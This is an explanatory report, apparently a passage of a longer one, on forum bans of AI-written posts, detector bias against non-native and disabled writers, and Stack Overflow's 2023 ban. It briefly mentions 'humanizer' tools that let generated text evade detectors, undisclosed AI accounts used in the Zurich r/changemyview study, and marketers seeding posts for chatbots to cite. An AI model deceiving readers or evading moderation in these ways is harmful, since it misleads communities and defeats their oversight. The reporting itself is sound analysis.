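
Limits on new accounts are the simplest tool. Under Discourse's default settings, a new account that pastes answers like the Sunday reply can post only ten at first, and moderators don't have to decide whether any are AI-generated. Honest newcomers face the same limit, but few will want to post that many replies on their first visit.

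The moderator who complained about the thesis-like topics set up an AI agent to deal with them. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and works inside Discourse:

1. A new member starts a topic in one of the forum's main categories.
2. The agent checks the text for signs that a model wrote it.
3. If it finds them, it flags the topic and sends the member a polite explanation, with references to the guidelines and advice on how to take part.
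4. A moderator can release the topic if the flag is wrong or the case is borderline.

The moderator in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* reports that the agent has been "very accurate", that members have changed their behaviour, and that the team now spends far less time on the problem and avoids the arguments. The claim about arguments is believable even if the agent makes mistakes, because every member gets the same calm message rather than one from a volunteer tired of repeating it.

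The accuracy of the flags is harder to judge, because the moderator gives no counts. The message goes out before a person has checked the flag, so a newcomer who wrote every word might take offence and leave without complaining, and the moderators would never learn of the error. They could estimate how often the flags are wrong by checking a random sample of flagged topics, though they couldn't be certain who wrote each one.

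This agent would also miss the Sunday reply because it scans new topics, not replies. Extending it to replies would mean checking many more texts, most of them shorter and so harder to judge.

Reddit moderators can share their decisions about bots through an app called Bot Bouncer. As fsvreddit explains in *Bot Bouncer*, people submit suspicious accounts to the subreddit r/BotBouncer, where software and human reviewers classify them. In other subreddits that install the app, it checks new posts and comments and bans any author on the list of bots, so a bot that comments in many of these subreddits needs to be caught only once.

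The best figures on the work such a tool requires come from Bot Bouncer's predecessor, BotDefense, which ran from 2019 to 2023. It started with a list of 879 accounts, most of them more annoying than malicious, and grew to cover 3,650 subreddits. It may have saved thousands of moderators time, but a small group of other volunteers did much of the work for them. They wrote in their closing statement that they had spent "countless hours" finding and reviewing accounts, writing code and considering appeals.

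Sharing decisions also spreads mistakes, since one wrong classification can shut a person out of many communities at once. When BotDefense banned someone by mistake, it lifted the ban everywhere it had imposed one. It did so for about four accounts a month, and described most of the other people who appealed as criminals or karma farmers. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of bans and the number of innocent people who never appealed.

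These shared lists are a poor fit if a person pasted the Sunday reply. fsvreddit describes Bot Bouncer as a tool against bots and other harmful accounts, and someone who occasionally pastes a chatbot's answer isn't clearly either. Each subreddit's moderators would still have to deal with that member.

### What Reddit does as a company

Reddit announced its main measures against bots on 25 March 2026. In a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would introduce a system for labelling bots, remove more spam, and check suspicious accounts, as PPC Land reports in *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

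Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has labelled the profiles of permitted automated accounts "App", according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit asked developers to register their bots and encouraged them to keep separate accounts for automated and personal use. It also reported removing about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone saw them. That figure covers all spam and malicious accounts, whether or not they used a language model.

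If an account shows signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, Reddit may ask its owner to prove that a person is using it. At first this meant using Face ID or a passkey, a login key stored on the owner's phone or computer. The company was also considering World ID, which uses a face-scanning device. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* adds that Huffman expected such requests to be rare and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The company doesn't want to know who its members are, because many value their anonymity.

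In July 2026, Reddit described how it screens for spam (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). The company said it looks at signals "right when an account is created" so that it can stop suspicious accounts before they post. It also said it uses language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" among accounts that do post. For example, ten accounts might recommend the same hard drive within an hour, each in a different subreddit. Each comment could look harmless alone, and a volunteer who moderates only one of those subreddits would have little chance of noticing the pattern.

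Reddit reported that its improved systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that its users saw 20% less spam than a year before. Hutchinson treats the 23 million daily spam views as a significant increase in inauthentic activity, but Bloomberg reports that Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools. Either more spam or better tools would raise the number caught, so that number alone can't show whether inauthentic activity increased.

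The 20% fall is more useful, since a filter is meant to reduce what people see. But Reddit presumably measures exposure by counting views of posts it later identified as spam. If spammers got better at avoiding detection, measured exposure would fall even if people saw just as much spam. Reddit's figures also don't show how much of the spam was AI-generated, so they can't be compared with estimates of how many Reddit replies come from models.

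There is some outside evidence that the screening affects marketers. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM tries to get chatbots to mention brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day, but that Reddit had since taken some of them down. She keeps posting regularly so that chatbots always have something to cite.

### What proof of a person leaves unsolved

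Passing one of Reddit's checks shows that a person was present at the time, but not who writes the account's comments. A member could use Face ID and then paste a reply from ChatGPT into a thread.

Reddit's checks can help against bot accounts, but they were never meant to deal with pasted answers or AI-edited comments. Engadget reports that Huffman told users the company's current aim was to make sure a live human was behind each account. He called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)".

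These checks may not stop every bot account either. Someone could pass a check and then let the program keep posting, at least until the account attracted attention again. Novaknown points out that Reddit only checks accounts it suspects, and argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed because each had a researcher behind it. That is probably true of any single account, but the researchers used 34, and a limit on how many accounts one person can verify would make such an operation harder. The limit would not affect someone who pastes AI answers from a single account.

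Reddit lets each community set its own standards for AI writing, according to Help Net Security, so volunteer moderators decide what to do about a pasted answer. This depends on moderators wanting to keep such text out, and marketers can become moderators too. Ahmed told Bloomberg that some of her customers in niche industries found it easier to get chatbots to cite them after creating their own subreddits. A report about a planted recommendation in one of those subreddits may go to the company that planted it.

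## Are blanket bans fair to people who write with AI help?

A ban on pasted chatbot answers places little burden on honest members, who can still write their own replies. A ban on AI editing and translation is harder to justify, because some people can't easily take part without that help. Moderators defend it partly as protection for those people and partly because they can't tell a translated comment from a generated one. Protecting people is a better reason to advise them against using AI than to ban it. The difficulty of telling comments apart is real, but forums have gentler ways to handle it than turning people away.

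### What people lose

When Hacker News put its ban on AI-edited comments in writing, a member called chrystianpl, who has dyslexia and speaks English as a second language, asked whether it covered grammar checks. In the discussion that usefulposter started, chrystianpl said they had been downvoted on an earlier account for their style and grammar, not their content. Other members rightly replied that nobody can know why strangers downvote, but someone who believes their grammar lost them votes will still feel safer with a grammar check.

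Another member, chorkpop, appealed to the social model of disability, which attributes disability to the barriers people face rather than to their bodies or minds. On this view, a forum creates a disability when it takes away a tool dyslexic people rely on. 3rodents replied that brilliant dyslexic people had been online since the start, and that it was more hostile to make them feel they needed AI to produce perfect prose. yellowapple answered that other people had nitpicked their writing for just as long and would now nitpick their choice of tool. 3rodents is right that people managed without AI, but this argument leaves out those who left.

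The ban may also affect people who dictate. BeetleB told dang in a reply that they sometimes dictate comments because of health problems. Some dictation software uses a language model to add punctuation and remove false starts, so a literal reading of the rule could cover comments dictated this way.

Language help matters most when the wording has to be exact. In *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance*, a member of the Julia forum describes spending a couple of hours on a policy proposal about software licences, using AI to sharpen it and saying so. The member was then asked to "refrain from the use of AI in the discussion." The member argues that it is unfair for a community to invite the whole world, work in English, expect legal precision and forbid language help, while native speakers set the standard.

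A ban on AI editing does little harm in a thread about a broken script, but a lot in a debate about a project's rules. Someone with limited English who knows why a backup script fails on Sundays can write "I think problem is `%w`, use `%u`" and nobody will misunderstand. A licensing policy in clumsy English could commit people to something its author never intended.

People without a disability or a language barrier also ask to be allowed to write with AI. One writer with a full-time job says they would not have posted at all if they hadn't drafted with AI, and worries about parents who have only half an hour to contribute. Lack of time is a weaker reason for an exception, because readers are short of time too.

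Older tools may not be an adequate substitute for AI help. The member surround recommended a spell-checker and the kind of grammar checker Microsoft Word has had since the 1990s, but yellowapple called those checkers notorious for missing errors and objecting to correct sentences. Newer checkers can make a member's writing look AI-generated. In mid-2026, dang told a member whose posts the site had classed as AI-generated that he had looked into similar cases before. Most of those people were using a tool, such as a grammar checker, that they didn't think of as AI editing but that left traces of a language model in their text. A member can therefore break the rule while trying to follow surround's advice.

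### Does a ban protect them?

In March 2026, dang explained that the ban on AI editing is meant to protect members who don't realise how badly others will receive a comment they have run through ChatGPT. He had seen many people "getting flamed" for this and didn't want those who worry about their English to suffer for trying to improve it. He thought the same applied to disabled members, though for different reasons. In 2025, he had written that the site would be better off with what non-native speakers originally wrote, and that they nearly always do fine, but that a nervous newcomer couldn't know this.

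There is some support for dang's view of readers. He pointed to a comment by uni_baconcat, whose colleagues and professors put up with mistakes but not with AI-generated text. Another commenter, surround, linked to a case in which a non-native speaker had polished a post with a model and readers said they preferred his own version. yellowapple didn't "believe a single one of those people", and that suspicion is hard to rule out, because people can easily praise someone's authentic voice without meaning it. A fair test would show readers the same comment in imperfect and AI-polished English, without saying which was which, and compare the votes. Nobody seems to have run one on a forum. Experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust fit dang's warning, but they didn't compare AI help with imperfect English.

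A contributor to *I don’t want to read LLM output*, another Julia discussion, adds that recognising a word is easier than recalling it. Learners may therefore understand a model's English without noticing how bad it is. They may also miss a change in meaning, such as the loss of "I think" from the Lisbon woman's translation.

Some non-native speakers also warn against relying on AI because they became fluent by writing awkward English online for years. This is good advice for people who want to learn the language, but some only want help with a practical problem, such as getting a backup to work.

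All this gives members good reasons to leave their comments unedited, but it doesn't give a forum much reason to forbid editing. The harm dang describes comes from hostile readers, and moderators can act against hostility directly. The Hacker News guidelines already discourage shallow dismissals. The member nottorp suggested adding that picking on grammar is one, and yellowapple thought picking on AI use was one too.

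Advice could warn nervous newcomers as clearly as a ban that using AI may draw suspicion, and it would let members who know the risk decide for themselves. A dyslexic member, for example, might rather be suspected of using AI than be mocked for spelling mistakes. Under a ban, hostile readers could also quote the rule against that member.

In dang's defence, his rule is closer to advice than it looks. He says the written rules exist mostly to give moderators a basis for explaining what the site is for, and that this one must be "applied cautiously and with care". Kim_Bruning, who was close to one such case, appreciated the moderators' care.

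But a member deciding whether to post sees only a rule with no exceptions. A conscientious person may obey it literally or stay away, while a bolder one uses a grammar check and is probably never challenged. Another member, edanm, asked whether getting a synonym from an AI counts. A written exception for small corrections would help conscientious members. However, precise rules invite arguments about technicalities, as the administrator of Toot Wales found when an AI agent appealed its suspension, and dang says he deliberately resists making the rules precise.

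### Translation as an excuse

A better argument for a broad ban is that people lie about how they used AI. In *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance*, one member says the Julia community's complaint is about certain users who repeatedly have a model generate a reply and then, when challenged, pretend they used it only for translation, "when nobody writes like that". The member says nobody there has seriously proposed banning translators. On Hacker News, johndough says he hears the same excuse from students and can see why a site would forbid all AI use instead of arguing "for the thousandth time" about whether someone understands what they have written.

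Even the case that started the Julia discussion is hard to classify. The member who complained had spent hours on the proposal. The person who had used the phrase "AI slop" replied that it referred to a different post, a response that had appeared within ten minutes and didn't address the point. Both accounts could be accurate, since the same person can use a model carefully for one post and carelessly for another. Moderators may therefore do better to judge each comment than to decide whether a member is honestly using AI to translate.

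Nobody seems to have counted how often the excuse is false. Careful translations attract little attention, so the cases moderators remember probably make false excuses look more common than they are. For the same reason, BeetleB asks dang not to punish the many who use AI editing well in order to limit the few who don't.

Some projects that ban AI-generated conversation still allow translation. Godot, a free program for making video games, forbids AI-generated text in communication between people but accepts machine translation if a human wrote the original (*godot changes to our contribution policies with regard to ai*).

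One participant in *I don’t want to read LLM output* finds this distinction arbitrary, and asks why people may use AI to make up for weak English but not for trouble explaining a statistical model they understand. Another member answers that people discover what they don't understand by trying to explain it. A third says that members who post text under their account's name implicitly promise that they wrote it, and suggests that they ask themselves whether they are the primary author.

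Readers can also compare a translation with its original, or a corrected post with a dyslexic member's misspelt draft. If a model turns a vague idea into a clear explanation, they have nothing to compare it with and can't tell how much of the understanding was the member's own. That makes translation and correction a sensible place to draw the line, although it doesn't show that people who explain things badly deserve help any less.

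In the same discussion, a non-native speaker crossed that line. They had spent about eight hours discussing a subject with Gemini and Claude, and Claude wrote the final document. Another participant hoped that someone who cared that much would spend ten more minutes cleaning up the prose. The non-native speaker replied that the text was well structured and needed no changes. This may be a difference in taste, or it may show how hard it is for a learner to see what is wrong with a model's English.

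### The r/opensource ban

In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general community for open-source software, introduced new rules on AI. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, reports that the rules mainly banned software that uses AI, was written by AI, or is meant for AI. But the moderators also told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", because they said they couldn't tell AI writing from AI translation.

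A project now had to be at least a year old, with an existing community and about three or more contributors. The person posting it needed a Reddit account at least a year old with a significant record of contributions. Registered nonprofits could skip these minimums with approval. One member had maintained a package for nine years without AI. The package had more than 300 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, but it no longer qualified because it had only one contributor.

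Another moderator, ssddanbrown, had learned of the changes from moderation notifications. "I don't agree with that rule," ssddanbrown wrote of the language rule. "Especially so with how it was said." Wolvereness, who had announced the rules, acknowledged that moderators had no objective way to apply the AI policy and that removals would depend on their discretion.

The moderators were at least frank about their reason, and they were probably right that they couldn't distinguish generated announcements from ones people had written themselves and then translated. They had to either accept some generated announcements or exclude people who had translated their own writing, and their rule excludes those people. Read literally, it even excludes a developer who writes imperfect English without any AI, since it is addressed to people who don't speak the language rather than people who use a particular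 tool.

The language rule also seems largely unnecessary, because the requirements for age, community and contributors already exclude most recently generated projects. Moderators can check those requirements without studying the prose.

Members who try to post and then ask for an exception get a permanent ban. The moderators linked this rule to an estimated 20 such messages a day. At three minutes each, answering them would take an hour. Volunteers may reasonably refuse to do that, but a notice saying that moderators don't answer such requests would save nearly as much time without banning anyone for asking.

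### Do detectors treat non-native writers worse?

The best-known evidence that AI detectors are more likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language is from 2023. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (summarised in Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, *Different Time, Different Language*, 2026). On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the exam essays and 5.1% of the American ones. About a fifth of the exam essays were wrongly flagged by all seven.

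Those essays were unusually predictable, and many detectors measured predictability. A writer with a small vocabulary tends to choose common words, as a model does. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, describes a further test in which ChatGPT edited the essays. Detectors wrongly flagged far fewer of the exam essays after ChatGPT replaced their words with more native-sounding ones, but they flagged more of the American essays after it simplified them. AI editing therefore made the Chinese students' writing look more human to the detectors of 2023.

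The two groups also differed in age and in what they were writing, so language may not explain the whole gap. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector available in 2025, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 exam essays and none of the American ones. That error rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but the gap between the groups is still large, and the predictability of the essays didn't explain it.

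Researchers studying Czech found no consistent bias against non-native speakers. Their essays were less predictable than those by native speakers, apparently because Czech grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes, which are hard for a model to predict.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three detectors on 72 research abstracts published by 2021. Half the abstracts came from authors at institutions in English-speaking countries, though an institution's location is only a rough guide to an author's first language. The table compares the two studies' results for text that was written before ChatGPT or is known to be written by people.

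| Human-written texts | Detector | Non-native writers wrongly flagged | Native writers wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English essays | average of seven, 2023 | 61.3% | 5.1% | Liang and colleagues, as given by Al Ali and colleagues |
| the same English essays | Plagramme, 2025 | 23.1% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Czech essays | Plagramme, 2025 | 2% | 1% | Al Ali and colleagues |
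| English abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 0% | Pratama |
| English abstracts | ZeroGPT | 13.9% | 19.4% | Pratama |
| English abstracts | DetectGPT | 36.1% | 27.8% | Pratama |

The newer results show no single direction of bias. GPTZero's error rate of zero comes from only 36 abstracts in each group, so the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. Published abstracts are also more polished than most forum comments.

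The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's first language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and one older method flagged all of them. The study can't measure bias against non-native writers because it had no native writers for comparison, but a forum that chose a poor detector would accuse nearly everyone.

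Park and colleagues also tested versions of the manuscripts that professional editors had corrected by hand. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31.6% of these, a higher share than of the originals, while another detector, MAGE, flagged 7.6%, down from 16.7% of the originals. Even human editing can therefore raise or lower the chance that a detector will flag someone's writing. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, which supplied the manuscripts and sells editing.

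*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four free detectors, including one that Park and colleagues also tested, on American school essays. The best scored 0.85 for recall (the share of a given kind of text that a detector recognises) on essays by students who weren't learning English and 0.77 on essays by students who were. It scored 0.81 on disabled students' essays and 0.84 on others'. Another detector did better on disabled students' essays. The paper treats low recall as a sign that a detector mistakes human writing for AI, but some of its other figures don't fit that definition. Its results are therefore safer evidence that gaps vary between detectors than of how many students' essays a detector would mistake for AI.

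### Autistic and other disabled writers

Autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI to write emails and essays, and some suspect that their formal or repetitive style is to blame. Chambers and Kelley tested this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026) by running an AI detector on about 60,000 posts from Reddit communities for autistic people and from general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the others. The gap was slightly larger when they cut all the posts to 300 words.

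These results come from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model, so they are weak evidence about the detectors a forum might use now. Posts from the autism communities were not more predictable on average, which makes the usual explanation for detector bias less likely here. The same detector, it appears, flagged 93.1% of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study, so its errors evidently depended far more on the kind of writing than on whether the writer was autistic.

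There seem to be no comparable figures for dyslexic writers or people who dictate. Claims that current detectors discriminate against these groups are plausible but untested.

### When people use AI for editing

The best current detectors seem to pose a fairly small risk to people who write longer English texts without AI. The risk is much greater for people who write a draft and have a model improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested this on research abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. After a Google Gemini model rewrote them to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

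Karr and colleagues describe the result as a penalty for honest editing, but they asked for a rewrite with at least some changes, so a simple grammar check might have had a smaller effect. Pangram's score is meant to measure how much AI help a text has had, so a high score for a rewritten abstract may be correct. The score becomes unfair when a moderator takes it as proof that the member contributed nothing.

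Non-native writers may face a higher risk here too. Pratama had Gemini and ChatGPT each edit the same 72 abstracts to make them clearer. GPTZero labelled 18 of the 72 edited versions from non-native authors as entirely AI-written, compared with eight of the 72 from native authors. Perhaps the models changed the non-native authors' sentences more. The choice of model made a bigger difference. GPTZero gave this label to 27.8% of Gemini's versions and 8.3% of ChatGPT's.

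Translation causes a similar problem, at least for older detectors. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 14 detectors by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. The detectors correctly classified 96% of ordinary human writing but only 76% of human writing that a machine had translated into English.

Someone who wants to deceive moderators can run a generated reply through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to avoid detection. After Karr and colleagues did this to the AI-written and AI-edited abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4% of them. A forum that punished members based on these detectors' scores would be more likely to catch someone who used AI to tidy up their own draft than someone who pasted in a generated answer after running it through a humanizer.

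### False accusations

AskHistorians has AI-powered bots, but Gilbert writes that members rarely accuse them of using AI. Members more often accuse real people with expertise, in one case a famous historian with a long record in the community. She says the targets are often people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. Her team has also accused people wrongly, and she has seen members withdraw from the community afterwards.

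Gilbert gives no counts, so it is unclear how much more often these groups are accused. Her account is still more informative than a detector test because it describes what happens to people on a forum. People who leave without saying anything would not appear in any log of appeals.

The study by Morgenstern and colleagues suggests why some groups might have more trouble. The researchers collected 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont about what made writing seem AI-generated. The students disagreed about the signs, citing both strange grammar and a lack of mistakes, and both fancy and plain words. They often found neutral writing suspicious, but Wikipedia editors in the same study were more suspicious of enthusiasm.

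The researchers conclude that people often react to writing that doesn't fit its setting. That would be hard on somebody who learned English from textbooks. Readers may suspect a faulty machine if the person makes mistakes, or ChatGPT if the person writes correctly but too formally for a casual thread. The researchers didn't record who wrote the suspected texts, so they can't confirm this.

An accusation of AI use isn't always about authorship. When students in the survey saw a short conversation in which someone says "this feels very chatgpt", some took the remark as criticism of the other person's attitude.

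In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a LessWrong member describes writing a comment about why people idealise foreign cultures and having a model check the grammar. The member says the comment was then removed under the site's rule on AI text. The member supports removing low-effort AI writing, but thinks removing original ideas because of how they sound defeats the rule's purpose. LessWrong's current rule allows light AI editing, so it should permit this comment if the moderators believe the member's account.

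### Safeguards

Moderators can first stop members from publicly accusing each other of using AI. AskHistorians removes all such accusations, and BeetleB would like Hacker News to forbid calling other people's comments "AI slop", because the resulting argument distracts readers more than the comment does. Members can still report their suspicions privately. Readers get no warning when a suspicion is right, but people who are wrongly suspected don't have to defend themselves publicly.

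Moderators can also give a specific reason, such as "this setting doesn't exist", which an honest member can check or dispute. If they only say "this looks like AI", the member has to prove that it isn't. Wikipedia's editors have become less likely to explain themselves when they tag pages as AI-generated. In January and February 2026, between 63% and 78% of their tags came with an explanation of at least four words, according to Morgenstern and colleagues. By August and September, only 20% to 26% did, and many of the rest gave just a link. The links may save time for other editors, but they are little use to a newcomer who wants to know what was wrong.

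Appeals can correct some mistakes, and AskHistorians has a system for them. The best evidence that appeals matter comes from universities. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes four cases of alleged AI misconduct that the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales published in July 2025. The ombudsman wholly or partly upheld three of the four complaints. Three of the four cases involved international or second-language students. In one case, the university had never considered whether its detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

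Four published cases can't show how often universities get it wrong. They do show the value of an outside reviewer, which forums rarely have.

Posting the original beside a translation is the most useful safeguard for people who write in another language. NixOS already asks for this, and the member who complained on the Julia forum suggested also treating the original as the authoritative version. Readers who doubt a translation can then run the original through a different translator.

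The original gives moderators a second text to examine, but they can't be sure a person wrote it, because a model can generate Portuguese as easily as English. A forum could keep the original in a collapsible section so the thread doesn't double in length.

Dyslexic members could do something similar by keeping their unedited draft and showing it to a moderator if asked. They shouldn't have to post it, since they may have wanted to keep its mistakes private. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation before punishing anyone. But few people keep a revision history for an eighty-word comment, and someone who dictates may have no written draft. In those cases, a moderator could ask about the comment's content before removing it. Someone who has fixed the Sunday backup script should be able to explain, even in limited English, what happened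 when they changed `%w` to `%u`.

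## Do the bans work?

A ban on AI-generated replies could succeed by reducing the number of those replies, saving readers and moderators time, or giving human members a reason to stay. A ban may achieve one of these but make another worse. Suppose a ban cuts a forum's AI replies from 100 a week to 40, but the moderators spend ten extra hours a week examining suspicious comments, and five regular members quit after moderators wrongly remove their comments as AI-generated. Most readers would call that ban a success, though the moderators might not.

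Most of the evidence concerns the number of AI replies, which is easier to estimate than other outcomes. Stack Overflow is the best-documented case because its owner and moderators argued publicly about the ban over the summer of 2023.

### Stack Overflow's ban and the 2023 strike

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release, because many were wrong and volunteers couldn't check them fast enough. The site let moderators suspend a member for 30 days on a first offence. It also made new members wait 30 minutes between their first posts, up from three.

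AI answers then became much rarer, if the company's own estimate is right. In June 2023, Philippe published figures in *GPT on the platform* on behalf of Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Members had been posting about 700 AI answers a week early in the year, or 2.5% of all answers, but only 70 to 100 a week by June.

The company based this estimate on drafts. The site saves a draft whenever somebody stops typing for several seconds, so an answer pasted in one go usually leaves fewer drafts than one typed on the page. Plenty of people write their own answers elsewhere and paste them in, so the method can't identify individual AI answers, only track whether the share of answers with few drafts rises or falls. The fall may also have causes other than the ban, since people could have tired of pasting ChatGPT's answers or learned to edit them first.

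On 29 May, Stack Exchange (2023) told moderators to stop suspending people for AI answers because it had decided that enforcement was doing harm. When it tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release, they wrongly flagged 32% as AI-generated. Requiring two detectors to agree still left a false positive rate of about 12%. Under the new policy, moderators could act only on a "freely given" admission by the person who had posted the answer. A leftover chatbot remark about its knowledge cutoff counted as an admission, but suspicious timing, a familiar style or a moderator's intuition did not.

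The company also found that moderators were suspending members in Pakistan for AI use 3.6 times as often as the country's share of participation would predict, and members in the United States 0.6 times as often. It blamed bias in the detectors. One commenter pointed out that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more, and the company had no figures on that.

Philippe's main argument that moderators were suspending innocent people was that the suspensions implied more AI answers than the company estimated the site was getting. Before the ban, about 0.4% of members who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% were. If each of those suspended members had posted just three AI answers, the site would have been getting at least 330 a week. The company estimated under 100, so many of the suspended members had probably written their own answers.

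This depends heavily on the draft method. Earlier in the year, when the method produced an estimate of 700 AI answers a week, a minimum of 330 would have been consistent with it. The conflict appeared only after people who pasted answers had had months to learn that they might be suspended for it. Someone who pastes an answer and then rewords it for a few minutes will save drafts like anybody else. Philippe accepted that a change in behaviour could explain the gap, but thought the evidence for such a change was weak.

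He also linked the suspensions to a 42% fall in the number of frequent answerers since ChatGPT's release. He argued that these users hadn't run out of questions to answer, because the number of questions per frequent answerer was still rising. But that ratio rises whenever answerers leave faster than askers, whatever their reason, and some may have lost interest in competing with a chatbot.

His strongest evidence came from appeals. Company staff could confirm nearly all other kinds of suspension but often couldn't confirm that a suspended member had used AI. Many suspensions for AI use therefore lacked proof that anyone else could check, although this doesn't show the members were innocent.

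On 5 June 2023, moderators and other volunteers went on strike. They objected that the company was now letting almost any AI answer stay up, and they also had other complaints, such as restrictions on access to the site's data. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reports that over 1,100 people had signed their open letter by 9 June, including more than 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators. During the strike, spam often stayed up for at least half an hour.

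The May instruction still let moderators suspend anyone who posted many poor answers, provided they gave poor quality as the reason. Many opponents of AI bans prefer a similar rule. It didn't satisfy the strikers, probably because they would still have had to check the quality of every suspected answer, which volunteers couldn't keep up with in 2022.

The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange withdrew the instruction, and Philippe apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Moderators could again act against an answer if they had one strong sign or several weak ones that it was AI-generated, and the company could ask them which signs they had used. The lists of signs are secret at the moderators' request, because publishing them would help people avoid detection. One moderator wrote that, apart from the length of suspensions, things were "pretty much back"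 to how they had been.

Stack Overflow still has a ban, but the evidence moderators now need is less clear, because the company intended the August 2023 standard to last only until a working group wrote a permanent one.

### Studies of the bans

The best evidence that bans reduce AI answers comes from smaller sites in the same network. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared communities that had banned AI answers by April 2023 with those that hadn't. They ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and counted an answer as AI-generated if the detector gave that a probability above 90%. Both groups had similar shares of AI answers before the bans. Afterwards, the share dropped sharply in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others.

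The detector's mistakes matter less than usual here because similar mistakes in both groups would cancel out. The cause of the drop is less clear. Some people may have stopped posting AI answers, and others may have learned to disguise them. Moderators may also have deleted some before the researchers collected their data, in which case readers saw fewer AI answers but moderators had no less work.

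Ma and colleagues matched 15 communities that had bans with 85 similar ones that didn't, and compared how the two groups changed from week to week. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% and the number of answers per question stayed about the same. But the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%.

In communities outside science and technology, questions rose by nearly a quarter, while quick accepted answers fell from roughly 20% to 13%. Science and technology communities showed no clear change in either.

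The researchers think people asked more questions because they expected answers from humans. If so, the bans gave members a reason to take part. The loss of quick answers is a drawback, though, and suggests that some askers had been satisfied with AI answers. An asker can accept a wrong answer, so this doesn't show that the AI answers were good. The data cover only ChatGPT's first four months, and a ban in 2026 would remove many more correct answers.

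None of the matched communities received more than about 525 questions in a week, so Stack Overflow can't have been one of them. *Unraveling the Impact* examines Stack Overflow's ban by comparing the site with the AskProgramming subreddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex than the subreddit's and got more upvotes. But members posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time.

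The drop in posting may have had little to do with the ban, because ChatGPT had just given programmers another place to ask questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023) attributes the decline to ChatGPT. It compares Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, all of which ChatGPT was less likely to affect, and estimates that posting fell by 15.6%. The published version of the research estimates that activity fell by 25% within six months, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*.

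Since ChatGPT and the ban arrived within a week of each other, both studies may partly be measuring the same change and attributing it to different causes. Their results also differ on votes, which the 2023 study found fairly stable. *Unraveling the Impact* uses Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT to try to separate the two causes, and reports that this supports its findings. But a block also stops people from asking ChatGPT their own questions, which a forum's ban doesn't do.

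AI-style wording spread across the Stack Exchange network despite its many bans. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) searched 3.8 million answers on 170 sites, excluding Stack Overflow, for 56 words that models overuse, such as "ensure" and "crucial". From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu made 1,000 comparison lists of equally common words, and none rose by more than about 7%.

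On the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, the words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary vocabulary, but they didn't become more common on the most edited third. The difference was related to how often authors revised their own answers, and corrections by other people explained little more. This is some evidence against the idea that people avoid posting AI text where others are likely to correct it. Perhaps people who keep improving their answers had less use for ChatGPT.

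Liu had no record of which sites had bans, so the study can't show whether the bans slowed the rise. Ma and colleagues have a list of 18 communities with the date of each ban. Researchers could use it to check whether use of the words rose less in those communities than in others, although some of the others may have introduced bans after April 2023.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing the share of AI replies on forums with and without a ban at a single point in time would be much less informative than these studies. Suppose models write 3% of the replies on a forum with a ban, down from 5% a year earlier, and 1% on a forum without one, up from 0.8%. The current figures alone would make the ban look useless or harmful, even though the share of AI replies fell only on the forum that has it.

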